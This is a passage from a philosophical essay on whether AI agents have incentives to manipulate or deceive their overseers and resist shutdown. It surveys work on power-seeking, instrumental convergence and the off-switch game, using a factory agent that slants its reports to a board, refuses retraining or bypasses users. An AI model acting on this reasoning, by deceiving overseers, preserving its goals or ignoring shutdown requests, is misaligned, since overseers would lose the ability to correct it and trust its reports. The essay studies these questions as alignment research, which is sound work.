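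He argues that such a request can change the agent's choice in two ways. First, the request is evidence. People seldom ask a useful machine to stop for no reason, so a request, especially an urgent one, should make the agent think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. The agent may then prefer shutdown. This argument does not require rejecting any of Thornley's six assumptions. The First Theorem still applies, but because the agent's preference has reversed, the theorem now implies that the agent will help bring about the shutdown.

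The other route is to deny an assumption, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent between a history in which it complies with a request to stop and one in which it obstructs that request. Such an agent objects to defying requests, but it may not object to touching the button when nobody has asked it for anything.

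The evidential argument has some force even for an agent that counts only parts. Suppose the board asks for a one-quarter suspension because an engineer suspects a crack in the boiler. If the factory stops, it makes nothing this quarter and 100 parts next quarter. If it carries on, it makes 200 parts over the two quarters, or none if the boiler explodes at the start. The agent prefers to stop if it puts the chance of an explosion above one half. But suppose the board asks for the suspension because the presses have no guards and someone may lose a hand. If injuries don't slow production, this request tells the agent nothing about how many parts the factory will make, so its preference doesn't change. An agent that had already inspected the boiler more closely than the engineer would learn nothing from the boiler request either. A request changes an agent's preference only to the extent that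 the overseers know something relevant to the agent's goal that the agent doesn't, an idea the off-switch game formalises.

Thorstad concedes that his reply would not work for agents that are largely unconcerned with morality and human preferences, or badly confused about them. He thinks that anyone who expects future systems to be like that has to argue for it, and that Thornley's case for the difficulty of full alignment falls well short of showing it. An agent can fail to do everything people want and still stop when they warn it of a catastrophe. It is fair to ask for such an argument when the prediction is about real machines. The parts-counter, however, is defined as having no concern for morality or human preferences, so for that agent only the evidential argument remains.

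Timing limits that argument too. Thorstad asks whether agents will honour requests to stop, and he explicitly sets aside the requirement that they not deceive anyone. In his model, the agent decides what to do about the button after the request arrives. A slanted report comes earlier and is meant to keep the directors from learning about the missing guards. If it succeeds, they never make a request from which the agent could learn anything. An agent that expects the board's judgement to contain useful information about parts has a reason to keep the board well informed. On subjects where it expects to learn nothing useful, its choice of report still depends on the added chance of approval, the stake and the cost.

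## How many goals give rise to the incentive

Soares and colleagues claimed that most possible utility functions would give an agent an incentive to manipulate or deceive its programmers. The cost-benefit condition settles the matter for one agent at a time, whereas "most" is a claim about the whole range of goals an agent could have. The claim applies the instrumental convergence thesis to approval: almost any goal goes better if the people in charge let the agent carry on, so almost any agent has a reason to make sure that they do. Written out, the argument has five premises:

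1. How well the agent's goal turns out depends on the overseers' verdict.
2. The agent can influence that verdict by manipulation.
3. Approval serves the goal better than refusal does.
4. Nothing in the goal counts against manipulation as a means.
5. No honest option does as well.

An expected-utility maximiser that meets all five will manipulate its overseers. Every premise excludes some goals.

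### Goals that fail a premise

An agent that wants only to print one batch of labels correctly, and finishes on Tuesday, has little interest in what a review board decides on Friday. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would just delay the milk. Such goals can still give rise to a small incentive to manipulate if the agent can't be certain that it has succeeded. Suppose the labels are right with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the board's approval would allow another week of checking, which would raise this to 99.95. The agent then has a reason to influence the board, but a slanted report that makes approval ten percentage points likelier improves the chance of correct labels by only 0.005 of a percentage point.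 Almost any drawback to slanting the report would outweigh that gain.

An agent may also be able to achieve its goal equally well whichever verdict the board reaches. For example, an agent that wants the minutes of the board's meeting to be accurate can record a suspension as accurately as an approval.

Whether the premise about influence holds depends on the agent's situation as much as on its goal. If an agent wants to prove a theorem, and the board approves exactly when a mechanical checker accepts the proof, the agent has no report to slant. If it can tamper with the checker, however, it can manipulate approval that way instead.

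An agent that wants its machines to last as long as possible prefers suspension, because idle machines don't wear out. It has no use for approval, but it has a reason to send the board an alarming report to get suspended. The agent therefore fails the premise about approval and pushes the board in the other direction, but it still isn't honest. Soares and colleagues' claim covers manipulation in either direction, so it doesn't need that premise.

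An agent's other goals can include respect for people's wishes, or some other objection to manipulation. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that approval serves one of an agent's goals therefore doesn't show that the agent would manipulate people to get it, since the agent acts on all its goals together. Whether the other goals prevent manipulation depends on how much weight the agent gives them. For example, an agent that counts a lie as a loss of 5,000 parts will still tell one that makes approval ten percentage points more likely if more than 50,000 parts depend on approval. Thorstad calls the extreme case "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some achievable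 goal so highly that it outweighs even the harm of disempowering humanity.

Honesty may also work better. If an agent wants as few defects as possible, and the board judges it by defects, its best work may make approval so close to certain that it would gain almost nothing by slanting what it tells the board.

Gallow proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible goals favour one and infinitely many favour the other. Listing goals therefore can't settle how common the ones that favour manipulation are. A claim that "most" goals favour it has no meaning until we specify how to compare the two infinite sets.

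### Counting goals by rearranging them

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives one way of counting goals. The environment is a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function can be rearranged by shuffling its numbers among the states. The paper defines one action as tending to be better than another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its possible rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

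Suppose an approved factory can settle permanently into any of nine lines of production, while a suspended factory can only stand idle. Each of these ten conditions has a different reward, and the agent cares about its average reward over the long run, so it wants to end up in the condition with the highest reward. Standing idle has the highest reward in a tenth of the possible ways to assign the rewards, and the agent prefers approval in the rest.

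The general proof starts with a reward function that makes the smaller set of destinations best, and shows that swapping its rewards with those of matching destinations in the larger set makes the larger set best. Every reward function that favours the smaller set therefore has a partner that favours the larger one. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, when moving left means death. Death leads to one "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of ways for the game to continue. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

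They interpret the result in terms of power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure by how well an agent could do on average across goals. But the option that gives an agent more power isn't always the better one for most goals. In one small environment they constructed, going north gives the agent more power than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3 on their scale), yet north is the better move for only a third of random goals. So even if approval makes an agent more powerful, it doesn't follow that most goals favour approval. We have to count the goals directly, as in the ten-conditions example.

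The results of Turner and colleagues apply to agents that act optimally, which real systems rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended these results to a much wider class of decision-makers, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

The ten conditions give a stronger result for manipulation than for survival. Even the one goal in ten that ranks the idle factory highest gives the agent a reason to care about the board's verdict, because the agent then wants to be suspended. If the agent can influence the board without giving anything up, all ten goals give it a reason to do so, either for or against suspension, as Thornley's theorems would lead us to expect. But the model assigns rewards only to the factory's final condition, not to how it got there, so the agent has no objection to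 the means by assumption.

### The random agent

Reward functions are a rather special kind of goal, because they add up a score over time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more general model: an agent makes a series of choices, chance intervenes between them, and everything leads to one of a finite number of final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and nobody knows its utility function. To represent this ignorance, Tarsney defines a random agent as one whose utility function comes from a probability distribution with three properties:

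- *Symmetry:* swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment of utilities more or less likely.
- *Regularity:* the distribution gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small.
- *Non-uniformity:* the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals.

A random agent tosses a fair coin between options that it values equally.

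In this model, power is the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One range can be wider than another in several ways, which lead to different predictions about a choice between two positions.

| How the more powerful position compares with the other | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Chooses it with a probability above one half |
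| It can improve on the other's lotteries in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| It offers all the other's lotteries, and more, after a relabelling of the outcomes | Chooses it with a probability of at least one half |
| It can improve on the other's lotteries in every direction, after a relabelling of the outcomes | Chooses it with a probability above one half |

Tarsney applies the first of these comparisons to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows from doing nothing. With a little idealisation, a surviving agent can get the same lottery by staying idle, and it can usually get others too.

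We can extend this reasoning to the factory agent's report. A slanted report has a 90 per cent chance of approval and a plain one 80 per cent. Suppose that slanting is free and that the outcomes include nothing about how the agent won approval. An agent that slants can then reproduce the prospects of the plain report exactly, by leaving the machines off in one out of every nine cases in which the board approves. The factory then runs 80 per cent of the time. The slanted report offers everything the plain one offers, and more, so a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. (On this idealisation, an agent that likes an idle factory best has no need to frighten the board, because it can leave the machines off after an approval.)

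The result depends on slanting using up no parts. If it uses up even one, the plain report offers a chance of a full thousand parts, which the slanted one does not, and neither report offers all of the other's lotteries. Tarsney shows that agents may accept a loss or a risk to gain power, but how much they accept depends on their utility functions.

Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents do. Suppose there are ten outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and draw evenly from the other nine. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the other nine at about 8 per cent each. An agent that finds nine outcomes excellent and one terrible prefers the first option, which guarantees an excellent outcome,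 while the second gives it a 92 per cent chance of one. An agent that finds one outcome excellent and the rest worthless prefers the second, because a 25 per cent chance of the excellent outcome is better than one in nine. A board's verdict can present the same kind of choice if, for instance, approval commits the factory to one product for ten years and suspension leaves the decision open.

Tarsney expects convergence to be a better guide when an agent has a real chance of near-total control over outcomes, because such control suits almost any goal. It is a weaker guide where many parties hold power and seeking more is risky. One quarterly review gives the factory agent nothing close to total control. Power in this sense also need not come at anyone's expense. If some friends will accept whatever pizza topping any one of them suggests, each has complete power over the order. Likewise, if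 a board would approve when asked openly, the agent gains nothing by deceiving it.

### When the means are part of the outcome

The count so far has been made as if forged and honest approval were the same outcome. Gallow allows the agent to care about the difference by using what he calls a "grand world" decision, in which the description of each possible world includes the agent's action. He supposes that our expectation of how much the agent values a world is the same for every world, that the actual value is as likely to be above this expectation by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and that learning how much the agent values one world gives us no information about how much it values the others.

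So for any two actions, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. It has exactly a one-half chance of preferring the slanted report to the plain one, however much slanting helps to win approval. A random agent may like or dislike worlds that contain forged certificates, and these preferences cancel out the general usefulness of approval.

When there are three or more options, Gallow does find some biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of these actions varies more from one possible set of desires to another, so they are more often the best option and also more often the worst. The effect is small for the factory's three reports. If desires follow a normal distribution, the agent chooses the slanted report about 34.8 per cent of the time, the plain one 33.5 per cent and the alarming one 31.7 per cent.

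Another bias favours actions that leave more choices for later. For example, an agent with random desires might be offered five prizes, one a day, where taking a prize ends the game. It takes the first prize only if it likes that one best, so it waits four times out of five. Approval usually leaves the factory agent with more to decide than suspension does, and to that extent this bias supports the convergence argument. But the bias can also favour risking death. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias favours roulette because it leads to more possible choices.

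The bias most relevant to overseers is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will choose between two prizes, and retraining would make it certain to choose the first. If it keeps its desires, it can have whichever prize it now prefers. Even if it also cares about whether its desires change, there are three possible results: it keeps its desires and takes the first prize, keeps them and takes the second, or is retrained and takes the first. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it refuses retraining two times out of three. An agent that wants to keep its desires would have a reason to mislead a board deciding whether to retrain it. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the underlying principle. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

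Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. One of his objections is that its supporters treat what would be valuable to have as if it were rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. This objection doesn't apply to the five premises, because the last one is about how manipulation compares with the agent's other options.

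The even odds between slanting and honesty depend on how Gallow distributes probability over desires, and Gallow says in a reply to commenters that objections should target this choice. His independence assumption is hard to accept for most goals. An agent that cares about parts will usually value two worlds about equally if they differ only in whether someone forged a certificate. Suppose the factory agent has its ordinary interest in parts and also a random taste for or against slanting reports, with either equally likely. Without this taste, the slanted report is worth 9.1 units more to the agent than the plain one, so the agent slants unless its distaste for slanting exceeds 9.1 units. If such tastes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 units, about 97 per cent of these agents slant. With a standard deviation of 50 units, about 57 per cent do, and the share approaches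 one half as the standard deviation grows.

Tarsney suggests something similar about power. If we don't know an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so allowing for both possibilities makes predictions less certain but doesn't necessarily reverse them. Soares and colleagues' "most" is therefore defensible for random goals when manipulation requires almost no sacrifice. The size of that majority depends on how strongly the goals favour or oppose the means themselves, which no theorem can determine.

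Nate Sharadin raises a different doubt in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*: convergence arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and existing accounts may not support the dangerous conclusions. The definition of an expected-utility maximiser supplies this account, since promoting its goal means raising its expected utility.

### Goals that fit the training

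In reinforcement learning, developers reward an agent for some actions until it behaves as they want, so its goal is not picked at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the counting argument still holds after this process. They assume that the agent learns some goal, and define the training-compatible goals as all the reward functions under which its behaviour in training was the best possible.

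Many different goals can fit the same training. In one set of experiments, researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fitted this training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue into states that it never visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change how the agent behaved in training, so every rearrangement is also compatible with that training. Suppose one of these goals gives shutdown a reward of 5 and another state a reward of 3. The agent can return to that other state repeatedly, but later visits count for less, so all the visits together are worth 1.5 times the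 state's reward. Continuing is then worth 4.5, and the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 3 and continuing is worth 7.5, so the agent continues. With *n* states that the agent can revisit in this way, each goal that favours shutdown can be matched with *n* different goals that favour continuing. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore favour continuing, which is 90 per cent when *n* is nine.

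The proof assumes that the agent is patient and that all rewards are zero or more. If running the factory had a negative reward, returning to it would lower the agent's total reward. The proof also assumes that nothing the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in its training, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the compatible goals.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Suppose you find somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You have never been in this situation, and you could steal the snake, kill it or frighten children with it. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because experience has taught you about theft in general. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, he argues, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. A system that has learned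 to honour requests to shut down may honour them in new circumstances.

Thorstad makes a related objection to Turner and colleagues, that their method depends on how finely we divide up the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the counting argument implies that most agents will go there. Anyone who accepts this conclusion has an easy way to make agents harmless. Rejecting it because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same means giving up counting states as a guide to what agents want.

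If we divide the factory's idle condition into 81 versions, according to which lights are on, and keep the nine lines of production, nine goals in ten now favour suspension, though nothing important about the factory has changed. The objection seems to me decisive against reading 90 per cent as a forecast.

Dividing the states differently changes which verdict most agents want, but it doesn't make them indifferent to the verdict. This weakens the claim about manipulation less, because an agent that wants to be suspended has a reason to alarm the board.

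Thorstad's point about general lessons does not settle which general lesson an agent would learn. Suppose that in training, auditors expose more than one slanted report in ten. At that rate even the plain parts-counter reports honestly, because slanting no longer raises its expected utility. An agent that objects to lying also reports honestly, so both goals are compatible with the training. "Don't deceive the board" and "don't deceive the board when it is likely to find out" are both general lessons that a capable learner could draw, not arbitrary reshufflings of rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the second possibility, in which a system with undesirable goals behaves as people prefer only as long as it predicts that its supervisors would penalise it for doing otherwise. Neither Krakovna and Kramar's theorem nor the snake example gives the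 probability of either lesson.

Thorstad thinks that broad training makes the benign lesson more likely. He asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the objection, which a simple game-playing agent could not. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, since a system that wanted approval for some other purpose would give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that a system intent on disempowering people would gain little by saying so.

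### What designers' choices change

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count describes what to expect without other information, and that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. The share of random goals that create an incentive to manipulate is therefore a poor estimate of the probability that a particular system will manipulate anyone.

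Deliberate design can also make the incentive more likely. Designers choose goals for their usefulness, and an agent can usually serve a useful goal better by continuing to work. An agent built to manage a factory, for example, would prefer full production to an empty building. Compared with picking a goal at random, design therefore makes it more likely that the overseers' verdict matters to the agent's goal and that approval serves that goal better. Designers also tend to give a useful agent the means to influence its overseers, because it can use the same reports to explain its work and to influence them.

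Developers can reduce the incentive through the other two premises, by trying to give the agent goals that count against manipulation and by arranging its work so that honest reports succeed. A random goal is as likely to favour forgery as to oppose it, but a developer who trains for honesty is trying to produce a goal that opposes it. The developer may fail, but the errors won't be random either. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, which came to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that needed approval at every stage of its training could similarly come to value approval for its own sake, and so have an approval term that nobody intended.

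## Agents that care about people but not about their approval

An agent whose goal favours people may still manipulate them. Suppose the factory makes vaccines, and its agent wants the public to be well and happy, with no separate interest in output. This agent would never poison the water supply to get its way. But its utility function has no approval term, and it has no objection to manipulation unless its designers counted honest treatment as part of people's good. Whether it would deceive the board depends largely on how sure it is that it already knows what is good for people, and on whether the directors could tell it anything new.

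### A chatbot that guesses correctly

Carey and Everitt illustrate the problem with a highly capable future chatbot whose user may or may not benefit from the conversation. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user, which affects whether the user asks it to stop. After hearing the user's request, it decides whether to stop. In the original example, developers trained the chatbot to keep people talking, but we can score any policy by how well the user does under it.

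Say the conversation is worth +1 to a user who benefits from it and −1 to a user who doesn't, that the two kinds of user are equally likely, and that stopping is worth 0. Under the *respect-obey* policy, the chatbot leaves the user alone and does what they ask. Users who benefit let it continue and the others stop it, so the expected utility is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Under the *manipulate-invert* policy, the chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they need, and then does the opposite of what they ask. A user who would have told it to stop now tells it to carry on, and it stops, so it stops in exactly the same cases as before. If the manipulation does no harm in itself, users get the same 0.5, and an agent that cares only about how things turn out for them has no reason to prefer either policy.

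Carey and Everitt return to vigilance and obedience, the two conditions that an indispensable agent could meet, to identify what the user has lost. A vigilant user asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation, and may also ask when it isn't necessary. An obedient agent would comply even with requests that the user would not actually have made. They also use a test called *non-obstruction*, which considers a given list of changes in the user's values, each paired with the accompanying change in their requests. An agent passes if, for every pair, leaving it running does the user at least as much good as shutting it down.

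The manipulate-invert policy is plainly disobedient, which harms the user if their values change and they come to want, above all, that the chatbot do as it is told. Respect-obey suits this user perfectly, but manipulate-invert now scores −1, and the user would be better off with the chatbot shut down.

Carey and Everitt prove that this is a general pattern. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values that leaves the user vigilant. Obedience is necessary because, for any policy that would ignore a shutdown request in even one situation, we can describe a user for whom being ignored in that situation is harmful enough to outweigh everything else the agent does for them. So an agent that guesses its user's values well but ignores shutdown requests serves the user well only while its guesses are right.

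### Seven directors and a million people

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a correctly specified goal of human welfare protects people from being killed or removed but doesn't protect their control over the agent. The agent can still gain by making a veto less likely, because only a few of the people whose welfare it is supposed to promote hold the veto. Operators, laboratory managers and regulators may also intervene for reasons largely unrelated to public welfare, such as legal liability or political pressure, so even a well-meaning agent can expect some interventions to hinder its goal.

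Suppose the agent in the vaccine factory example adds up the welfare of a million people, counting each person's welfare over the quarter as 1 unit. The board's approval would add 1,000 units by preventing illness. A slanted report makes approval ten percentage points more likely, so it adds 100 units in expectation. Even if being manipulated destroyed all of the seven directors' welfare for the quarter, the total would fall by only 7 units, so the agent slants the report. The harm to the directors could outweigh the gain only if the board had more than 100 members.

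Clark states the general condition as a threshold. Let ρ be the overseers' share of the population, and N the net gain from manipulating them, as a fraction of everything the goal could achieve. If nobody can lose more than their whole welfare, the harm to the overseers deters the agent only when

ρ ≥ N.

In the factory, ρ is 7 in a million and N is 100 in a million. For advanced AI as a whole, Clark assumes about 20,000 overseers among 8.1 billion people, which makes ρ about 2.5 in a million. Deterring manipulation that gained even a thousandth of the goal would require about 8 million people to hold the veto, 400 times as many as Clark assumes. The 20,000 is a rough assumption, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion much.

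This is one author's model, and the result depends on three conditions.

1. The goal adds up welfare across people, giving everyone equal weight. A goal that gave great weight to whoever is worst off might not accept serious harm to even one director.
2. The harm of manipulation falls only on the people manipulated.
3. The agent is "settled", meaning that it expects nothing useful from correction. It doesn't think the overseers could teach it anything about its goal or catch any mistakes in its work.

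The threshold also depends on assuming that the most the goal could achieve equals the population's total welfare. Most real systems affect welfare far less than that, and N can't exceed the share of welfare that the system contributes. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that would transform society. Clark gives no estimate of N and accepts that manipulating overseers may not be worth the trouble at all, in which case the argument wouldn't apply. The ratio ρ can also be much more favourable. If 200 members of a community of 10,000 oversee an agent that serves it, ρ is 2 per cent.

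Manipulation may itself reduce people's welfare, if control over one's own life is part of welfare. How much it does so depends on the theory of welfare. If welfare is only pleasant experience, a director who never discovers the deception loses nothing. On the philosopher James Griffin's account, desires free of manipulation are part of a good life, so the director does lose something, but the total loss is small because there are only seven directors. Martha Nussbaum's account includes control over one's environment among the things everyone needs to live well. If the board no longer provides an honest check on the factory, everyone who relied on that check loses something too. If a million people each lost one five-thousandth of their welfare, the total loss would be 200 units, twice what the slanted report gains.

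Clark accepts that the argument fails on accounts like Nussbaum's, and for goals that forbid manipulating anyone rather than counting it as a loss. This seems to me to concede a good deal. A goal that values everyone's informed control already includes an objection to manipulation, and the original question was about agents without one. What remains of the argument is a warning that designers have to count the control of everyone affected, not just the overseers' autonomy. They also have to make sure that this part of the goal survives training, which is difficult because control is so much harder to measure than illness or income.

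An agent can also make a veto less likely by behaving well enough not to warrant one. To distinguish this from manipulation, Clark suggests asking whether the agent's best policy would do worse if the directors were guaranteed an accurate view of its conduct. If not, the agent has earned their trust. A goal of welfare alone doesn't in itself favour either approach, but good work leaves the agent with less to gain from a slanted report, as the repaired safety guards did.

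### An agent that might be wrong

Relaxing the third condition changes the calculation much more. The engineer's request to stop the factory over a possible crack in the boiler mattered to the parts-counter only because the engineer might know something it didn't. A benevolent agent that is unsure what people want can learn many more things from them.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework for designing such agents. The agent's objective is to give a person what they value, but only the person knows what that is, so the agent has to infer it from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. In the game, an agent with a plan can go ahead without asking, propose the plan and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch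 Game* (2017) describes the agent's uncertainty as a move by Nature, which picks the value of the plan at the start. Only the human knows the result.

Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −6 to the public, with equal probability. If the agent goes ahead regardless, it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.

If it proposes the plan to directors who know its value and want what is best, they approve it when it is worth +10 and refuse it when it is worth −6. The agent then expects

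0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Deferring is worth 3 more than the best alternative, because it avoids a 50% chance of losing 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never does worse by deferring to a human who decides this way, and does better whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

The agent also does worse if it manipulates the directors. Talking them into approving the plan whether or not it is good lowers its expected utility from 5 to 2. Manipulation that leads them to approve the harmful plan half the time lowers it to 3.5. Unlike the parts-counter, which gained from every extra percentage point of approval, this agent gains from approval only when the plan is good, and manipulation makes the directors' verdict a less reliable guide to whether it is. The agent would therefore refuse to slant its report even if doing so had no other downside.

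The agent values the directors' power to stop the factory only to the extent that they use it more often when the plan is harmful, not because it respects the board's authority. If lightning sometimes stopped the factory instead, the agent would try to prevent it, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the plan is bad and the agent would learn nothing from it.

Real directors make mistakes. If they reach the wrong verdict with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

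0.5 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × 6 × *e* = 5 − 8*e*.

This falls to 2 when *e* is 37.5 per cent. Beyond that point the agent does better to go ahead without asking, even if the directors are still right more than half the time. Equal error rates are a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people are less likely to err when more is at stake, and their conclusion is similar. An agent defers when its own uncertainty is large compared with the human's unreliability. As an example of when an agent should not defer, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone. Nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows much better what it should do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent of this kind may ignore a shutdown command when the human is likely to choose badly.

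### When the directors have little left to teach

The agent is trying to learn what people want, so its uncertainty is unlikely to stay at fifty-fifty. The table shows how its deference changes as it becomes more confident that the plan is worth +10 rather than −6.

| Probability that the plan is good | Expected gain from deferring to perfect directors | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
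|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 6.25% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.6% |

An agent that is 99 per cent sure still prefers to consult flawless directors, but it ignores directors who are wrong one time in a hundred. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by consulting them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring is then optimal only if the human never errs.

Uncertainty isn't enough to preserve deference either. Suppose the agent has learned everything the directors know about people's needs and still gives the plan equal chances of being good or bad. It is as unsure as it was at the start, but it can predict the directors' verdict from what it already knows, so it would learn nothing from the verdict. Going ahead is worth 2 and being refused is worth 0. If the directors are cautious and would refuse, the agent is in the same position as the parts-counter. It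 gains from approval, so it has a reason to slant its report if doing so has a small enough downside. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The agent stops deferring once it has learned all it can from people, even if what it has learned is wrong or incomplete.

The agent may also be able to learn about the plan from sources other than the human's decision. In the original game, that decision is the only source, and the game's designers point out that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. At the factory, the agent might learn what the directors really think from a confidential survey, and then slant the report to get the formal vote it wants.

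An agent can sometimes get the information from a manipulated verdict. In a model by Carey and Everitt, a person wants one of three things and says which. Manipulation shifts the answer along by one, so that a person who wants the first asks for the second. A CIRL agent that believes it understands the shift manipulates the person and then shifts the answer back. It expects to score slightly more than the 2/3 it would get by asking honestly. But if manipulation shifts answers the other way, the agent scores −2/3, which is worse than shutting down, while honest asking still scores 2/3. Manipulation therefore destroys information only for an agent that can't undo its effect, and the agent uses its own model of people to judge whether it can.

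Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small chance of error can be enough to stop a confident agent deferring. In one example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Rob then books only in the 90 per cent of cases where the value is positive, and the average value in those cases is 45. Rob therefore does better to book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 per cent. Alice might misspeak, lie or not know what she wants, and a realistic model of people has to allow for all three.

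Neth distinguishes listening from deferring. Information is useful even when it is unreliable, and with a 2 per cent error rate, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, because it can go ahead whatever she says. Deferring would mean letting her answer determine whether it goes ahead. An agent can therefore consult its overseers sincerely and at length with no intention of stopping if they tell it to.

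Neth's other objection is that some agents might not value learning at all. Several alternatives to expected utility theory, including some that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, can require an agent to turn down free information. Agents that follow those theories fall outside this question, but an expected-utility maximiser may also turn down free information if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth thinks an advanced agent would have this doubt, since exact updating is generally too demanding to compute and any physical system can malfunction. I find this objection less worrying than the first, because the doubt would matter much only if it were large compared with the value of the information, whereas people often give misleading answers.

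Designers can't avoid these problems simply by keeping the agent very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty makes the agent more willing to wait but less useful, and this trade-off gets worse as the agent gets more actions to choose from.

### When the agent knows something the directors don't

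In the original game, the human knows everything relevant, but the directors of a factory don't, which is why they need reports. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study cases in which each side has private information but both want the same outcome.

In one of their examples, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

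| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user does best to say no on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an expected value of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant bypass the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and there is no conflict of interest.

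Honesty would work better still if the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had written. The user would then approve only the two good combinations, and the expected value would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is always an optimal arrangement in which it defers every time. A benevolent agent that can explain itself fully to people who will understand it has no need to bypass them. But full explanation may be impossible when the agent has read a million sensor logs and the board has only an afternoon to meet.

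Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less often, which is the opposite of the intended effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When the user can see the whole number, under the best policy the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant a somewhat wider channel for messages can also reduce deference. In these cases the two sides coordinate better and the user gains, insofar as the payoffs capture what the user wants. Garber and colleagues warn that they may not, in which case less deference could leave the user worse off.

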